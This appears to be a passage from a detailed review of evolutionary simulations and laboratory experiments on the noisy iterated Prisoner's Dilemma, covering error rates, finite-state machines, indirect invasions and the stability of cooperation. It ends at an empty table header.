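Ioannou also asks whether Tit for Tat can spread among defectors when everyone makes mistakes. In his example, 30 players each use either Tit for Tat or Always Defect, and each plays every other player and a copy of itself. If both error rates are 2%, Tit for Tat averages 2.25 against itself and Always Defect averages 1.06 against itself. When the two strategies meet, Tit for Tat averages 1.02 and Always Defect 1.21. The population averages follow from these four numbers, and the table also includes his second example, in which both error rates are 20%.

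| Tit for Tat players among the 30 | Tit for Tat, 2% errors | Always Defect, 2% errors | Tit for Tat, 20% errors | Always Defect, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.062 | 1.065 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 15 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| 29 | 2.21 | 1.20 | 2.22 | 2.27 |

At an error rate of 2%, a lone Tit for Tat player scores slightly less than the defectors, but two score more, and their lead grows with their number. These results are close to those calculated for Axelrod's coevolving populations without errors. The Tit for Tat players benefit because each player also plays a copy of itself. Without those matches, two Tit for Tat players would average 1.06 and the defectors 1.07, and it would take three to get ahead.

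When both error rates are 20%, Tit for Tat scores less than Always Defect however many players use it. Always Defect averages 2.29 against Tit for Tat, more than the 2.25 that Tit for Tat players get from each other. It first gains this advantage when both error rates reach about 19%. With only these two strategies available, cooperation could spread at any error rate below that, so the example cannot explain why Ioannou's evolving populations stopped cooperating at about a tenth of that rate. He warns against reading a threshold into it.

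### Ioannou's experiments with evolving machines

Each population started with 30 randomly generated machines of up to eight states. Every machine played 200 rounds against each of the others and against its own copy, with the usual scores. The 20 machines with the best totals went into the next generation unchanged. For each of the ten remaining places, the program drew two machines, favouring those with better scores, copied the better one and changed about one of the 25 elements in the copy's string. It did not use crossover. Ioannou did 30 runs of 500 generations at each error rate, with both types of error set to the same rate.

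With no errors or an error rate of 1%, the machines that prevailed were diverse, but all of them reacted to their opponents. Always Defect prevailed in 2 of the 30 runs at 1.5%, 5 at 1.7%, 9 at 1.9%, 15 at 2%, 22 at 3% and 25 at 4%. Ioannou places a threshold at 2%, where Always Defect wins half of the runs, but 30 runs are too few to locate it precisely. In the 2011 version of the study, Ioannou reported 19 wins for Always Defect at 2% and 22 at 4%, compared with 15 and 25 in the final version. Differences of that size can easily occur by chance, and in both versions Always Defect wins more often as the error rate rises.

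At error rates above 50% the winner changed, and Always Cooperate won 25 of the 30 runs at 60%. The behaviour was still mostly defection, because at that error rate a machine set to cooperate usually defects.

An earlier study gives numbers for what happened inside the populations. Ioannou and Nompelis (2009), in *Algorithmic Bounded Rationality, Optimality And Noise*, used nearly the same design, with 40 runs per condition and matches of random length that averaged 200 rounds. They reported these averages for the last generation:

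| Rate of both errors | Score per round | Accessible states | Cooperation reciprocity | Defection reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.85 | about 6.15 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 0.5% | 2.65 | 5.95 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 2.54 | 5.72 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 1.95 | 5.36 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 4% | 1.44 | 4.92 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

The random machines in the first generation had about 6.2 accessible states. Evolution without errors hardly changed that number, but higher error rates lowered it. Ioannou found the same pattern and concluded that simpler strategies have an advantage when errors are common. He compared this with blackjack, where elaborate card-counting methods are mathematically sound but made most people who tried them play worse.

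The evidence for simplification is weaker than the trend suggests. In the 2009 study, the machine that prevailed at a 4% error rate has five accessible states, only one fewer than the machine that prevailed without errors. Its behaviour is much simpler, though. It ignores its opponent, cooperating in one round and defecting in the next four, while the other machine responds to its opponent in several ways.

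Such a machine also seems unlikely to last. When no errors occur, copies of it cooperate in the same rounds and average 1.4 with one another. A mutant that always defects averages 1.8 against them, and a single mutation can produce it because only one of the five states cooperates. In the later versions of the study, Always Defect replaces the machine, as the payoffs suggest it would. Ioannou cites Volij's theorem in support of this outcome, although Volij derived it from a preference for simple machines, not from errors.

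Ioannou and Nompelis also changed the error rate halfway through a run. Populations that had evolved without errors averaged 2.77 in generation 250. When a 4% error rate began, the average dropped to 1.85 within one generation and then slowly to 1.51. In other runs, a 4% error rate ended after 250 generations, and the average climbed from 1.34 to 2.72 by the end. Most of the drop came at once because the machines had evolved without having to respond to mistakes. Recovery took longer because cooperative machines first had to evolve again.

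### Misperceived moves and mistaken moves

When both errors occur at the same rate, the results don't show which one harms cooperation, so Ioannou repeated the runs with one type of error at a time. The table shows how many of 30 runs ended with Always Defect as the winner.

| Error rate | Both types | Perception errors only | Implementation errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
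| 3% | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 4% | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| 20% | 29 | 27 | 26 |

Always Defect wins half of the runs at an error rate of about 3.9% when only perception errors occur, and at 5.3% when only implementation errors occur. Ioannou suspects that the threshold is lower with both types because two sources of uncertainty add more randomness to the model. A simpler explanation is that what matters to a machine is how often the move it registers differs from the move its opponent meant to make. With both error rates at 2%, this happens in 3.92% of rounds, which almost exactly matches the threshold for perception errors alone. The match is worse at lower error rates. Two error rates of 1.5% produce about 3% wrong signals and gave Always Defect 2 wins, whereas perception errors of 3% gave it 11.

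Implementation errors need a higher rate because they hurt the defector too: a defector that cooperates by accident gives its opponent points. False reports hurt only machines that respond to their opponents, since they don't change the play of a machine that always makes the same move. A cooperative machine that mistakes a defection for cooperation keeps cooperating, and the defector scores 5.

Always Defect won fewer runs with perception errors alone than with both types of error at the same rate, yet average scores were lower. Ioannou explains this by machines with a defecting absorbing state, such as Always Defect and Grim, which false reports cannot move out of that state. Two machines in that state defect against each other for the rest of the match, and without implementation errors they never cooperate even by accident. A run that Always Defect did not win was therefore not necessarily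 cooperative, and its number of wins is only a rough guide to how much cooperation was left.

The type of error also determines which strategies could restore cooperation. Contrite Tit for Tat plays like Tit for Tat but cooperates for two rounds after it has defected by mistake, so it doesn't answer the opponent's retaliation. This ends a feud that began with an implementation error. If the strategy instead mistakes the opponent's cooperation for defection, it retaliates without contrition and the feud continues. Neither Ioannou's nor Miller's machines can play Contrite Tit for Tat, because they don't detect their own errors. Ioannou's results for implementation errors may therefore look bleaker than results for players who notice their own mistakes.

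### Why Miller's populations fared better

Ioannou and Nompelis contrast their results with those of Miller, in whose experiments, they write, the evolution of cooperation "was not hindered drastically" by imperfect information. In his own summary, Miller mentions only significant differences among the strategies that evolved. The two designs differ in several ways, so the disagreement may come from the experiments' settings as much as from the game.

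The type of error explains part of the difference between Miller's and Ioannou's results. Miller's machines sometimes received false reports of their opponent's move but always made the moves they intended. Ioannou's main results combine both types of error. At a 2% error rate, Always Defect won 15 runs with both types but only 3 with perception errors alone. Below 2%, Ioannou's experiments are compatible with Miller's. The error rate matters just as much as the type. With perception errors alone, the number of runs Always Defect won rose from 3 at 2% to 19 at 4%. Two researchers who chose error rates a few percentage points apart could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether noise destroys cooperation.

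The number of states is an unlikely explanation. Ioannou repeated his experiments with 16 states, Miller's limit, and reports that the results held.

The effect of crossover is harder to judge, because Miller's algorithm used it and Ioannou's used only mutation, but neither study isolates its effect. In Axelrod's experiments against fixed opponents, crossover roughly doubled the number of runs that did substantially better than Tit for Tat, but those runs had no errors. In a population that has converged on one cooperative machine, crossover between near-identical strings changes little, whereas mutation keeps producing broken copies. That could favour cooperation in Miller's design.

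When Ioannou doubled and tripled the mutation rate, he found Always Defect "hugely favored". Bergin and Lipman had already shown in 1996 that the mutation rate can affect which behaviour evolutionary models select. A high rate fills the population with damaged machines, many of which cooperate with anyone or respond erratically, and a defector earns more against them than against machines that reciprocate consistently. The 2% threshold is therefore specific to one setting of the algorithm.

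The length of the runs probably doesn't account for the gap. If noisy populations first learned to cooperate and then slowly collapsed, a short experiment would show more cooperation than a long one. The 2009 experiments don't show this pattern. At an error rate of 4%, the average score was 1.34 after 250 generations in one set of runs and 1.44 after 500 in another. The slow fall after the switch from no errors to 4% shows that cooperation evolved without errors can last for a while once errors begin, but Miller's populations, like Ioannou's, did not start with such cooperation.

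The simplest reading is that the two studies agree about low rates of misperception, and that Ioannou's bleaker conclusion comes from adding implementation errors and raising the error rate. Only a rerun with Miller's string, his crossover and a range of error rates could show whether the algorithm also contributes to the difference.

### Noise as a training ground

A population can lose cooperation under noise and still evolve to play better. Ashlock, Kim and Ashlock (2009), in *Fingerprint Analysis of the Noisy Prisoner's Dilemma Using a Finite-State Representation*, evolved finite-state players at three noise levels for 6,400 generations, more than twelve times as long as Ioannou's runs. They saved samples at eight exponentially spaced points in the run to compare players evolved for different lengths of time and under different noise levels. They described the populations using fingerprints,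 from which they derived a measure of how fast the players' behaviour was changing, called evolutionary velocity.

Ashlock and colleagues describe players that had evolved with noise as having "a commanding competitive advantage". These players became more competitive even though their behaviour changed more slowly, which the researchers attribute to selection on a larger part of each player's string. Like Miller's false reports, noise triggers responses to defection that would otherwise go untested. The same explanation fits the sudden collapse in the 2009 experiments when errors began.

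Evolution with noise takes time to produce better players than evolution without it. In one analysis, Ashlock and colleagues held tournaments in which no two players came from the same evolutionary line and each noise level supplied a third of the field. Players that had evolved without noise had the best average rank among those sampled early in evolution, but the worst among those sampled later.

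In a tournament with random shocks that Bendor, Kramer and Stout ran in 1991, Tit for Tat came eighth out of 13. The winner, Nice-And-Forgiving, cooperated as long as its opponent cooperated often enough, and returned to full cooperation before its opponent did. It won the tournament despite losing its individual match with every opponent. An unforgiving program called VIGILANT beat every opponent and finished last. Ioannou's populations instead evolved towards machines that punish almost every defection. He doubts that generosity works in general, because it invites exploitation, and in a fixed field of 13 programs no mutant can arise that exploits the generous one.

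Another approach, described by Au and Nau (2006) in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, is to work out which defections are accidents in games with implementation errors. They entered several versions of their program in the noisy category of a 2005 competition with 165 contestants. Most finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that had many helper programs feeding them points.

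### What people do

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, tested in the laboratory whether people behave like evolved machines. Between September 2009 and October 2010, 384 people at Harvard played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, each against a series of anonymous partners. After every round the match continued with probability 7/8, so matches averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move and learned when their own had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. Ioannou calls these implementation errors, and at this rate most of his populations ended in Always Defect.

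Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 1.5 to 4 times that amount, depending on the treatment. Constant defection was the only equilibrium when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, but higher benefits allowed cooperative equilibria. Two control treatments also used the highest benefit, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other without errors.

| Measure | Noisy treatments with cooperative equilibria | Games without errors |
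|---|---|---|
| Cooperation straight after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Return to cooperation straight after it had broken down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
| Players whose strategy looks back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

The games without errors include the control and two earlier experiments. Players in the noisy treatments were much more lenient, meaning slower to punish, and somewhat more forgiving after a punishment. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time.

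Overall, players cooperated in 49% to 61% of their moves in the noisy treatments that had cooperative equilibria, and in 32% of moves in the treatment that had none. At the highest benefit, the cooperation rate was 78% without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16 and 59% with an error rate of 1/8. The 1/16 error rate therefore did not visibly reduce cooperation, although the computer reversed about one move per match.

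Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 strategies and used maximum likelihood to estimate the share of players using each, assuming that every player kept to one strategy and made occasional slips. They checked the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew. The most common cooperative strategies were Tit for Two Tats, a version of it that punishes twice, and variants of Grim that defect permanently only after two or three rounds of defection. Few players used Tit for Tat, which had been common in an earlier experiment without noise. Few used win-stay, lose-shift either, even at the highest benefit, where it was an equilibrium and evolutionary models had predicted it. Before the experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues had expected people to find it counterintuitive to cooperate after mutual defection, as this strategy requires.

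No strategy had a share above 30% in any treatment, and in every treatment a substantial number of people always defected. These players earned less than the cooperative ones in treatments where cooperative equilibria existed. Where none existed, Always Defect was the most common strategy and earned the most. Fudenberg and colleagues take the variety of strategies as a sign that people had not finished learning, and separate tests suggested that unselfish motives were not the main reason for cooperation when it was profitable. Some strategies are hard to distinguish because matches lasted only about eight rounds. For instance, a player who punishes for four rounds looks much like one who never forgives.

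They also tested a rule that had predicted cooperation well in games without noise. The rule is based on whether Tit for Tat is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play Tit for Tat or Always Defect. With noise, it is the best reply only when the benefit is at least 2.5 times the cost. But cooperation rose most between ratios of 1.5 and 2, so comparing these two strategies predicted people's behaviour no better than it had predicted that of Ioannou's populations.

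People thus sustained cooperation at error rates where evolved machines mostly did not. Starting conditions are a more likely reason for the difference than payoffs alone. Ioannou's populations began with random machines, against which defection scores well, and cooperation had to emerge from there. The laboratory participants knew the error rate, could take their own mistakes into account and had reason to expect that many partners would try to cooperate. The payoffs were similar. Under the usual scores, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is 40% of the range between the best and the worst score. In the laboratory it was 33% when the benefit was twice the cost and 43% when it was 2.5 times, and people cooperated about half of the time or more in both cases. However, the participants played only about eight to twelve matches each, too few to show how they would have played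 after 500 generations of copying the most successful players.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the laboratory study in 2016 and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, according to the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

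## 2012 to 2026: whether evolved cooperation lasts

Axelrod stopped his coevolving populations after 50 generations, and Fogel ran most of his for 200 and a few for 1,000. Such runs can show cooperation emerging, but García and van Veelen point out that they are usually too short to show whether it collapses. In 1991, Kristian Lindgren ran populations for up to 90,000 generations and saw them alternate between cooperation and defection. From 2010 onward, García and van Veelen worked out why such shifts should be expected whatever the strategy, and whether anything can slow them down.

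### From Tit for Tat to Always Defect

In their simulations the temptation payoff is 4, the other scores are the usual 3, 1 and 0, and a match continues after each round with probability 3/4, so it lasts four rounds on average. Against Tit for Tat, Always Defect expects 4 points from the first round and 3 from the rest, or 7/4 = 1.75 per round. The other payoffs follow in the same way (row strategy against column strategy):

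| | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always Defect** | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

These payoffs determine when an indirect invasion of a Tit for Tat population can begin. If Always Cooperate has drifted to a share a, a rare defector earns 1.75(1 − a) + 4a, while everyone else earns 3:

| Share of Always Cooperate | Payoff of a rare defector |
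|---|---|
| 0% | 1.75 |
| 40% | 2.65 |
| 56% | 3.00 |
| 70% | 3.33 |
| 90% | 3.78 |

Defectors therefore spread once unconditional cooperators make up more than 5/9 of the population, but they do not always take over. As they spread, Always Cooperate declines faster than Tit for Tat, which loses only the first round to them. In an infinitely large population where strategies grow according to how far their payoff exceeds the average, a few defectors take over only if Always Cooperate starts above 5/6, or 83%. If it starts at 70%, defectors spread at first, cut its share to about 32% and then die out, leaving the population able to resist defectors again. In a finite population, chance makes both thresholds less sharp.

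The three-strategy example also produces more cooperation than a full set of strategies would. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated it with 20 players and found that the population spent much of its time as a mixture of Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate. When they added every other deterministic strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move, cooperation fell noticeably. They argue that modellers who pick strategies by hand tend to overestimate cooperation, because two of the three usual choices are cooperative.

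### The way back

Populations of defectors can be undermined in the same way. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection, earns the same 1 point per round as Always Defect in a population of defectors, so it can drift in. A mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent averages only 0.56 against Always Defect but 2.25 against Suspicious Tit for Tat, because both cooperate from the second round. The mutant starts to spread when Suspicious Tit for Tat exceeds about 26% of the population.

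The newcomer doesn't drive out Suspicious Tit for Tat, which earns 3.25 against it by defecting once at the start. If no other strategy appears, the population settles at five newcomers for every Suspicious Tit for Tat player, and both strategies average about 2.88.

### Every equilibrium has an exit

Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof relied on several kinds of mutants being present together. In an indirect invasion, they arrive one after another. The first is neutral and spreads by chance until a second can gain an advantage from its presence. García and van Veelen showed that if further rounds are likely enough, every equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be invaded this way. Their result appeared in a working paper, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), and was published as *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016).

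The first mutant, like one of Boyd and Lorberbaum's, differs from the residents only in a response they never use. In a fully cooperative population it drops the punishment for defection, and in a less cooperative one it rewards an unexpected cooperative move. The second mutant exploits the change. Infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant outscores them, but all of them can be invaded in two or more steps. The result also holds for mixtures of finitely many machines.

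García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies will not end the cycles, because the theorem holds for all deterministic strategies, including ones that no computer could carry out. They argue that how mutation explores the set of strategies matters more for the level of cooperation.

The theorem guarantees that a way out exists, but a population may take a long time to find it. The theorem assumes play without errors, so it does not conflict with Boyd's finding that errors allow some strategies to be evolutionarily stable.

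van Veelen and García (2019), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, extended the analysis to games with complexity costs. As in Linster's simulations, such costs let Always Cooperate gain on Tit for Tat without the help of chance.

### Machines that gain and lose states

The simulations that García and van Veelen ran to test the theory start with a population of one-state machines that always defect. In each generation the program pairs the players at random, every pair plays one match, and roulette-wheel selection draws the next generation. A machine that mutates undergoes one of four changes:

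- it gains a state;
- it loses a state;
- it changes its move in one state;
- one of its transitions leads to a different state.

Any machine can turn into any other through a series of such changes. Tit for Tat becomes Always Cooperate in one step if the transition that follows a defection is redirected to the cooperating state. The number of states has no upper limit, but García and van Veelen set the rates of adding and deleting states so that machines eventually stop growing, because large ones slow the program down. They left out crossover because populations left equilibrium without it.

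With these scores, the average payoff equals 1 plus twice the cooperation rate, so an average of 2 points means players cooperate in half of their moves. In runs with 512 and 1,024 players and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, the average payoff repeatedly rose and fell as the population moved between defection and cooperation. The swings were smoother in the larger population. García and van Veelen's 2018 article plots these swings but doesn't give an overall average, so it shows that cooperation breaks down but not how much of the time it prevails.

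To find out what causes the breakdowns, they had to define when a population has left an equilibrium. They ranked the strategies by frequency and recorded only as many as were needed to cover 90% of the players, so that a few short-lived mutants would not count as a change. They then checked whether each departure began with neutral mutants and ended with a mutant that had an advantage. These indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the departures in populations above 500, and up to 100% with 1,000 players.

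They also needed to know whether the common strategies were equilibria. A machine has infinitely many possible rivals, so their program computes the best possible reply instead of testing each one. For each state of the machine, it finds the highest total payoff an opponent can still expect by cooperating or defecting now and playing optimally afterwards. Against Tit for Tat, these totals are 12 from the cooperating state and 9 from the defecting one. Dividing 12 by the average match length of four rounds gives 3 per round, which is what Tit for Tat earns against itself, so Tit for Tat is an equilibrium. Large populations spent nearly all of their time in such equilibria.

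A breakdown can take a long time. A population of 512 with this mutation probability produces about one mutant every 20 generations. The chance that drift carries a single neutral mutant to 5/9 of the population is about 1 in 284. Even if every mutant were an unconditional cooperator, reaching that share would take more than 5,000 generations on average. In a population of 30, the size Ioannou used, the chance is about 1 in 17, so small populations become vulnerable much sooner if mutants appear often enough.

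### A little population structure

In the models so far, every player has been equally likely to meet every other. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García, David Rand and Nowak allowed any finite-state machine as a mutant and varied how often players met others of their own kind. With repetition alone, cooperation was unstable. With a small amount of this population structure and a lot of repetition, the average level of cooperation was high.

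The payoffs from the earlier example show why a little population structure can have a large effect. Suppose a player meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. A rare defector then sometimes meets another defector and earns 1, while a rare Tit for Tat player among defectors sometimes meets another Tit for Tat player and earns 3.

| r | Share of Always Cooperate that lets defectors into a Tit for Tat population | Payoff of rare Tit for Tat players among defectors, who earn 1 |
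|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 1.20 |
| 1/3 or more | Never | 1.50 or more |

Population structure makes it harder for defection to replace cooperation and easier for cooperation to return. Once r exceeds 1/9, Tit for Tat can invade a population of defectors without a neutral mutant spreading first. Cooperation can then be common even if it doesn't last.

Later researchers have only partly taken this up. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, divided a population into groups whose members play one another, and noted that most earlier work had studied population structure and reciprocity separately. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) still lists random mixing as a limitation of previous models.

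### Trigger strategies that seemed stable

Kuan and Salecha (2020), in *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, reported populations that settled on cooperation and stayed there. The players were stochastic Moore machines, in which each state has a fixed move but the next state is drawn at random, with one set of probabilities if the opponent cooperated and another if it defected. The starting state is also random.

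Mutation has to change these probabilities while keeping their sum at 1. Earlier researchers added random noise to one probability and then rescaled the whole set. This creates a bias, because rescaling shrinks increases and enlarges decreases. Kuan and Salecha instead pick two probabilities from the same set, add a random amount to one and subtract it from the other. For example, a machine might answer a defection by defecting with probability 0.9 and cooperating with probability 0.1. If the random amount to be moved from cooperation to defection is 0.15, the program cuts it to 0.1, and the machine then always answers a defection with defection. Kuan and Salecha acknowledge that this cut-off may still introduce a bias near 0 and 1.

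Kuan and Salecha tested nine combinations of rules for choosing parents and survivors, running each 30 times for 1,000 generations. In every generation, twenty machines played each other, with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Cooperation emerged consistently in the four combinations where only the highest-scoring machines survived, with average scores close to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation did not dominate in the combinations where survival was random.

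In one run examined closely, the early machines mixed cooperation with occasional defection. Machines then became less forgiving, and defection increased. By about generation 65, almost none returned to cooperation after a defection, which made exploitation unprofitable. By about generation 110, the population had arrived at Grim. Most cooperative runs ended the same way. More forgiving or more exploitative mutants appeared but did not spread.

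This is good evidence that trigger strategies can resist the mutants that arise from them, but weak evidence that the strategies last. Kuan and Salecha reported averages over the 800 generations that followed the opening phase of each run. A population that defected completely for 80 of those generations and cooperated for the rest would still average 2.9. They write that they could not verify that any strategy was evolutionarily stable, because every mutant was related to the residents, so a very different strategy might still have invaded.

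A thousand generations is plenty of time for drift to erode retaliation among 20 machines, so something may have been preserving it. The most likely cause is the steady supply of mutants that occasionally defect, since a machine that forgives them loses points. Hourigan and Eck's artificial supply of defectors had protected retaliation in the same way.

### A machine that waits before it cooperates

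Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, designed a strategy called CORE with indirect invasions in mind. CORE keeps a count that starts at 0 and cannot exceed a fixed threshold, and it cooperates only when the count is at the threshold. The count goes up by one when both players make the same move. When their moves differ, it goes down by one, or straight back to 0 if it was at the threshold.

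Since CORE defects at every lower count, an opponent's defection raises the count and an opponent's cooperation lowers it. If nobody makes errors, CORE is therefore a Moore machine. With a threshold of 2 it looks like this:

| Count | Move | Next count if opponent cooperates | Next count if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | D | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | D | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, it is win-stay, lose-shift starting with defection, which is the machine that passed Binmore and Samuelson's test. With higher thresholds, it resembles Rubinstein and Abreu's cooperative equilibria, which also start with mutual defection and start over after any deviation.

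Zhang and colleagues use the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up c and the opponent gains b. They prove that CORE is an equilibrium if its threshold is at least c/(b − c). A player who defects against a cooperating CORE gains c once, but then goes through as many rounds of mutual defection as the threshold requires, earning b − c less in each round than from mutual cooperation. A threshold of 1 is enough when b = 2c, but the threshold must be at least 5 when b = 1.2c.

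Mistakes reduce cooperation more when the threshold is higher. If players make the wrong move in 0.1% of rounds, two CORE players cooperate in about 99% of their moves at a threshold of 5 and about 98% at 10. When Zhang and colleagues let 50 versions with thresholds from 1 to 50 compete, one with a moderate threshold became the most common.

Because of the waiting period, Always Cooperate cannot spread by neutral drift among CORE players, which is the usual first step in the collapse of cooperation. When the two strategies meet, their moves differ in every round, the count stays at 0, and CORE exploits Always Cooperate for the rest of the match. Zhang and colleagues compare CORE with CURE, a strategy that tolerates a limited surplus of defections by its opponent. CURE did slightly better than CORE when only those two competed, but Always Cooperate could drift into a population of CURE players,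 and CORE then took over.

The theorem still applies to CORE. Consider play without errors and a mutant that differs from CORE in one transition, staying at its highest count after a defection. The mutant opens like CORE, then cooperates unconditionally, and earns exactly what CORE earns. If it becomes common, Always Defect can exploit it. With errors, this particular mutant is at a serious disadvantage, because after the first mistake CORE drops to 0 and exploits the mutant almost indefinitely.

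Zhang and colleagues also tested CORE against all 65,536 deterministic strategies that depend on the last two rounds. They write that none of these can sustain cooperation in equilibrium when the benefit is 1.2 times the cost, and that cooperation increased sharply once they added a CORE strategy with a high enough threshold. The figure caption, however, gives a benefit of twice the cost for some of the results. CORE also outperformed the 241 strategies in a public software library of Prisoner's Dilemma players when the benefit was at least 1.4 times the cost, even with an error rate of 1%.

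These tests assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The mutants also come from a fixed list that leaves out most of CORE's close relatives, which could drift in and weaken it. The results therefore show how well CORE does against existing strategies rather than how long it would last if machines could mutate freely.

### Nowak's large populations

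In August 2026, Nowak reported nearly full cooperation under conditions where earlier models had produced defection (*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*). Each strategy is a list of probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round (4 probabilities) or the last two rounds (16). Every probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so no response is certain. Matches are endless, and payoffs are long-run averages.

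In each generation, every player picks one opponent at random, and both add the payoff from their match to their totals. Each player then revises its strategy. With a small probability, the mutation rate, it adopts a random new one. Otherwise it compares itself with another player, and the higher that player's score, the more likely it is to copy that player's strategy. The program sets each probability in a mutant's strategy to the minimum a third of the time, to the maximum a third of the time, and otherwise to a random value in between.

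The hardest tests were donation games in which cooperating costs a player almost as much as it gives the other. At a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.95, mutual cooperation earns each player 0.05 per round, while defecting against a cooperator earns 1. When strategies looked back two rounds and the cost was about 0.95, the median cooperation rate was 54% among 100 players, 97% among 1,000 and 99% among 10,000. When strategies looked back one round and the cost was 0.99, cooperation failed entirely in populations below about 2,500. Even in populations of 10,000, cooperation broke down when the cost rose from 0.997 to 0.998.

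The mutation rate also had to be right. For 1,000 players, a cost of 0.95 and fairly strong selection, the population cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between 0.03% and 4%. Nowak measured how long each phase lasted, in runs of 100 million generations:

| Phase | Effect of more frequent mutation |
|---|---|
| Defection | Shortens from around 100,000 generations to a few hundred, because mutation supplies the reciprocators that end it |
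| Cooperation, 100 players | Shortens steadily |
| Cooperation, 1,000 players | Lengthens to about 50,000 generations at a mutation rate near 0.03%, some 2.5 times its length when mutation is very rare |

At much higher mutation rates, random newcomers overwhelm selection and cooperation breaks down in populations of any size.

Nowak found that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift towards leniency, which is also the first step in García and van Veelen's account. He attributes the longer cooperative phases to the variety of strategies in a large population with frequent mutation, which slows this drift. With the payoffs of the earlier example, if mutation keeps 1% of the population defecting, Tit for Tat earns 0.0075 points per round more than Always Cooperate, an advantage of about 0.25%. As a rule of thumb, selection prevails over chance only when an advantage is larger than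 one divided by the population size. This threshold is 0.1% for 1,000 players and 1% for 100, so only the larger population would reliably keep its retaliation.

#### Does this contradict the instability result?

Evolved cooperation is not permanent. Nowak writes that it is never fully stable, and his cooperative populations do collapse, though often only after tens of thousands of generations. He also stresses that populations of defectors are unstable too. If defection breaks down quickly and cooperation slowly, a population can cooperate nearly all the time without ever reaching a permanent state.

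His model also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Players make errors, and no strategy looks back more than two rounds. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, ten mutants appear in every generation. García and van Veelen's populations produced one mutant every ten to twenty generations, so they were nearly uniform most of the time. Their matches lasted four rounds on average. Nowak found similar results when he let matches end at random, but his matches still averaged 1,000 rounds.

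Nowak's results count against a pessimistic reading of the theorem, that because cooperation's collapse is unavoidable, it must be rare when it costs nearly as much as it gives. They support García and van Veelen's view that mutation matters more than the sophistication of strategies. The same 65,536 two-round strategies that needed help from CORE in Zhang and colleagues' simulations reached the maximum payoff in all of Nowak's games, including one with a benefit of 1.2 times the cost. Zhang and colleagues assumed rare mutations and Nowak frequent ones, but the studies also used different error rates.

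The main reason for caution is how new strategies arise. Nowak draws mutants from the entire set of strategies, with a preference for extreme probabilities, and many games remained unresolved when he removed that preference. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) compared mutation to any strategy with mutation to similar ones and, as Nowak notes, found less cooperation when mutants had to resemble their parents. Finite-state machines that mutate by gaining, losing or rewiring single states also resemble their parents, so Nowak's cooperation rates may not carry over to them. Errors are another reason for caution. Some of Nowak's games lost efficiency when the minimum error probability reached about 1%, not far below the rate at which Always Defect began to win many of Ioannou's runs.

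## 2014 to 2026: strategies trained by search and written by language models

In most of the studies described so far, the members of a population play only one another. Other researchers look for the strategy that scores highest against a given field of opponents. Axelrod did this in his main 1987 experiment, where he evolved strings against eight fixed representatives of his second tournament. Later researchers used the same design with far more opponents and more varied players. A fixed field can't change in response to a strategy's success, so a machine that wins a tournament may not survive in a population of its own copies.

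### Training against a library of opponents

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained players against more than 170 strategies from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of Prisoner's Dilemma programs. Despite the title, they mainly used an evolutionary algorithm much like the one Axelrod used. Each generation had 40 candidates, ranked by their average score against the library. The best ten went into the next generation, and recombined and mutated variants filled the other places. The algorithm ran for 500 generations.

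Harper and colleagues trained several designs this way:

- a lookup table with 64 entries, which depends on the opponent's first two moves, its last two moves and the player's own last two;
- finite-state machines with 4 or 16 states, in Mealy form;
- a hidden Markov model with five states, which is a machine that chooses its moves and next states at random, with trained probabilities;
- small neural networks that receive facts about the match, such as the opponent's total number of defections.

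They also trained lookup tables that give probabilities instead of fixed moves, using a different search method called particle swarm optimisation.

They then held a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match. They repeated it 50,000 times because 53 of the strategies make random choices. In a second tournament, each move had a 5% chance of being reversed. The table gives the average score per round, with the rank in brackets.

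| Player | Without errors | With 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
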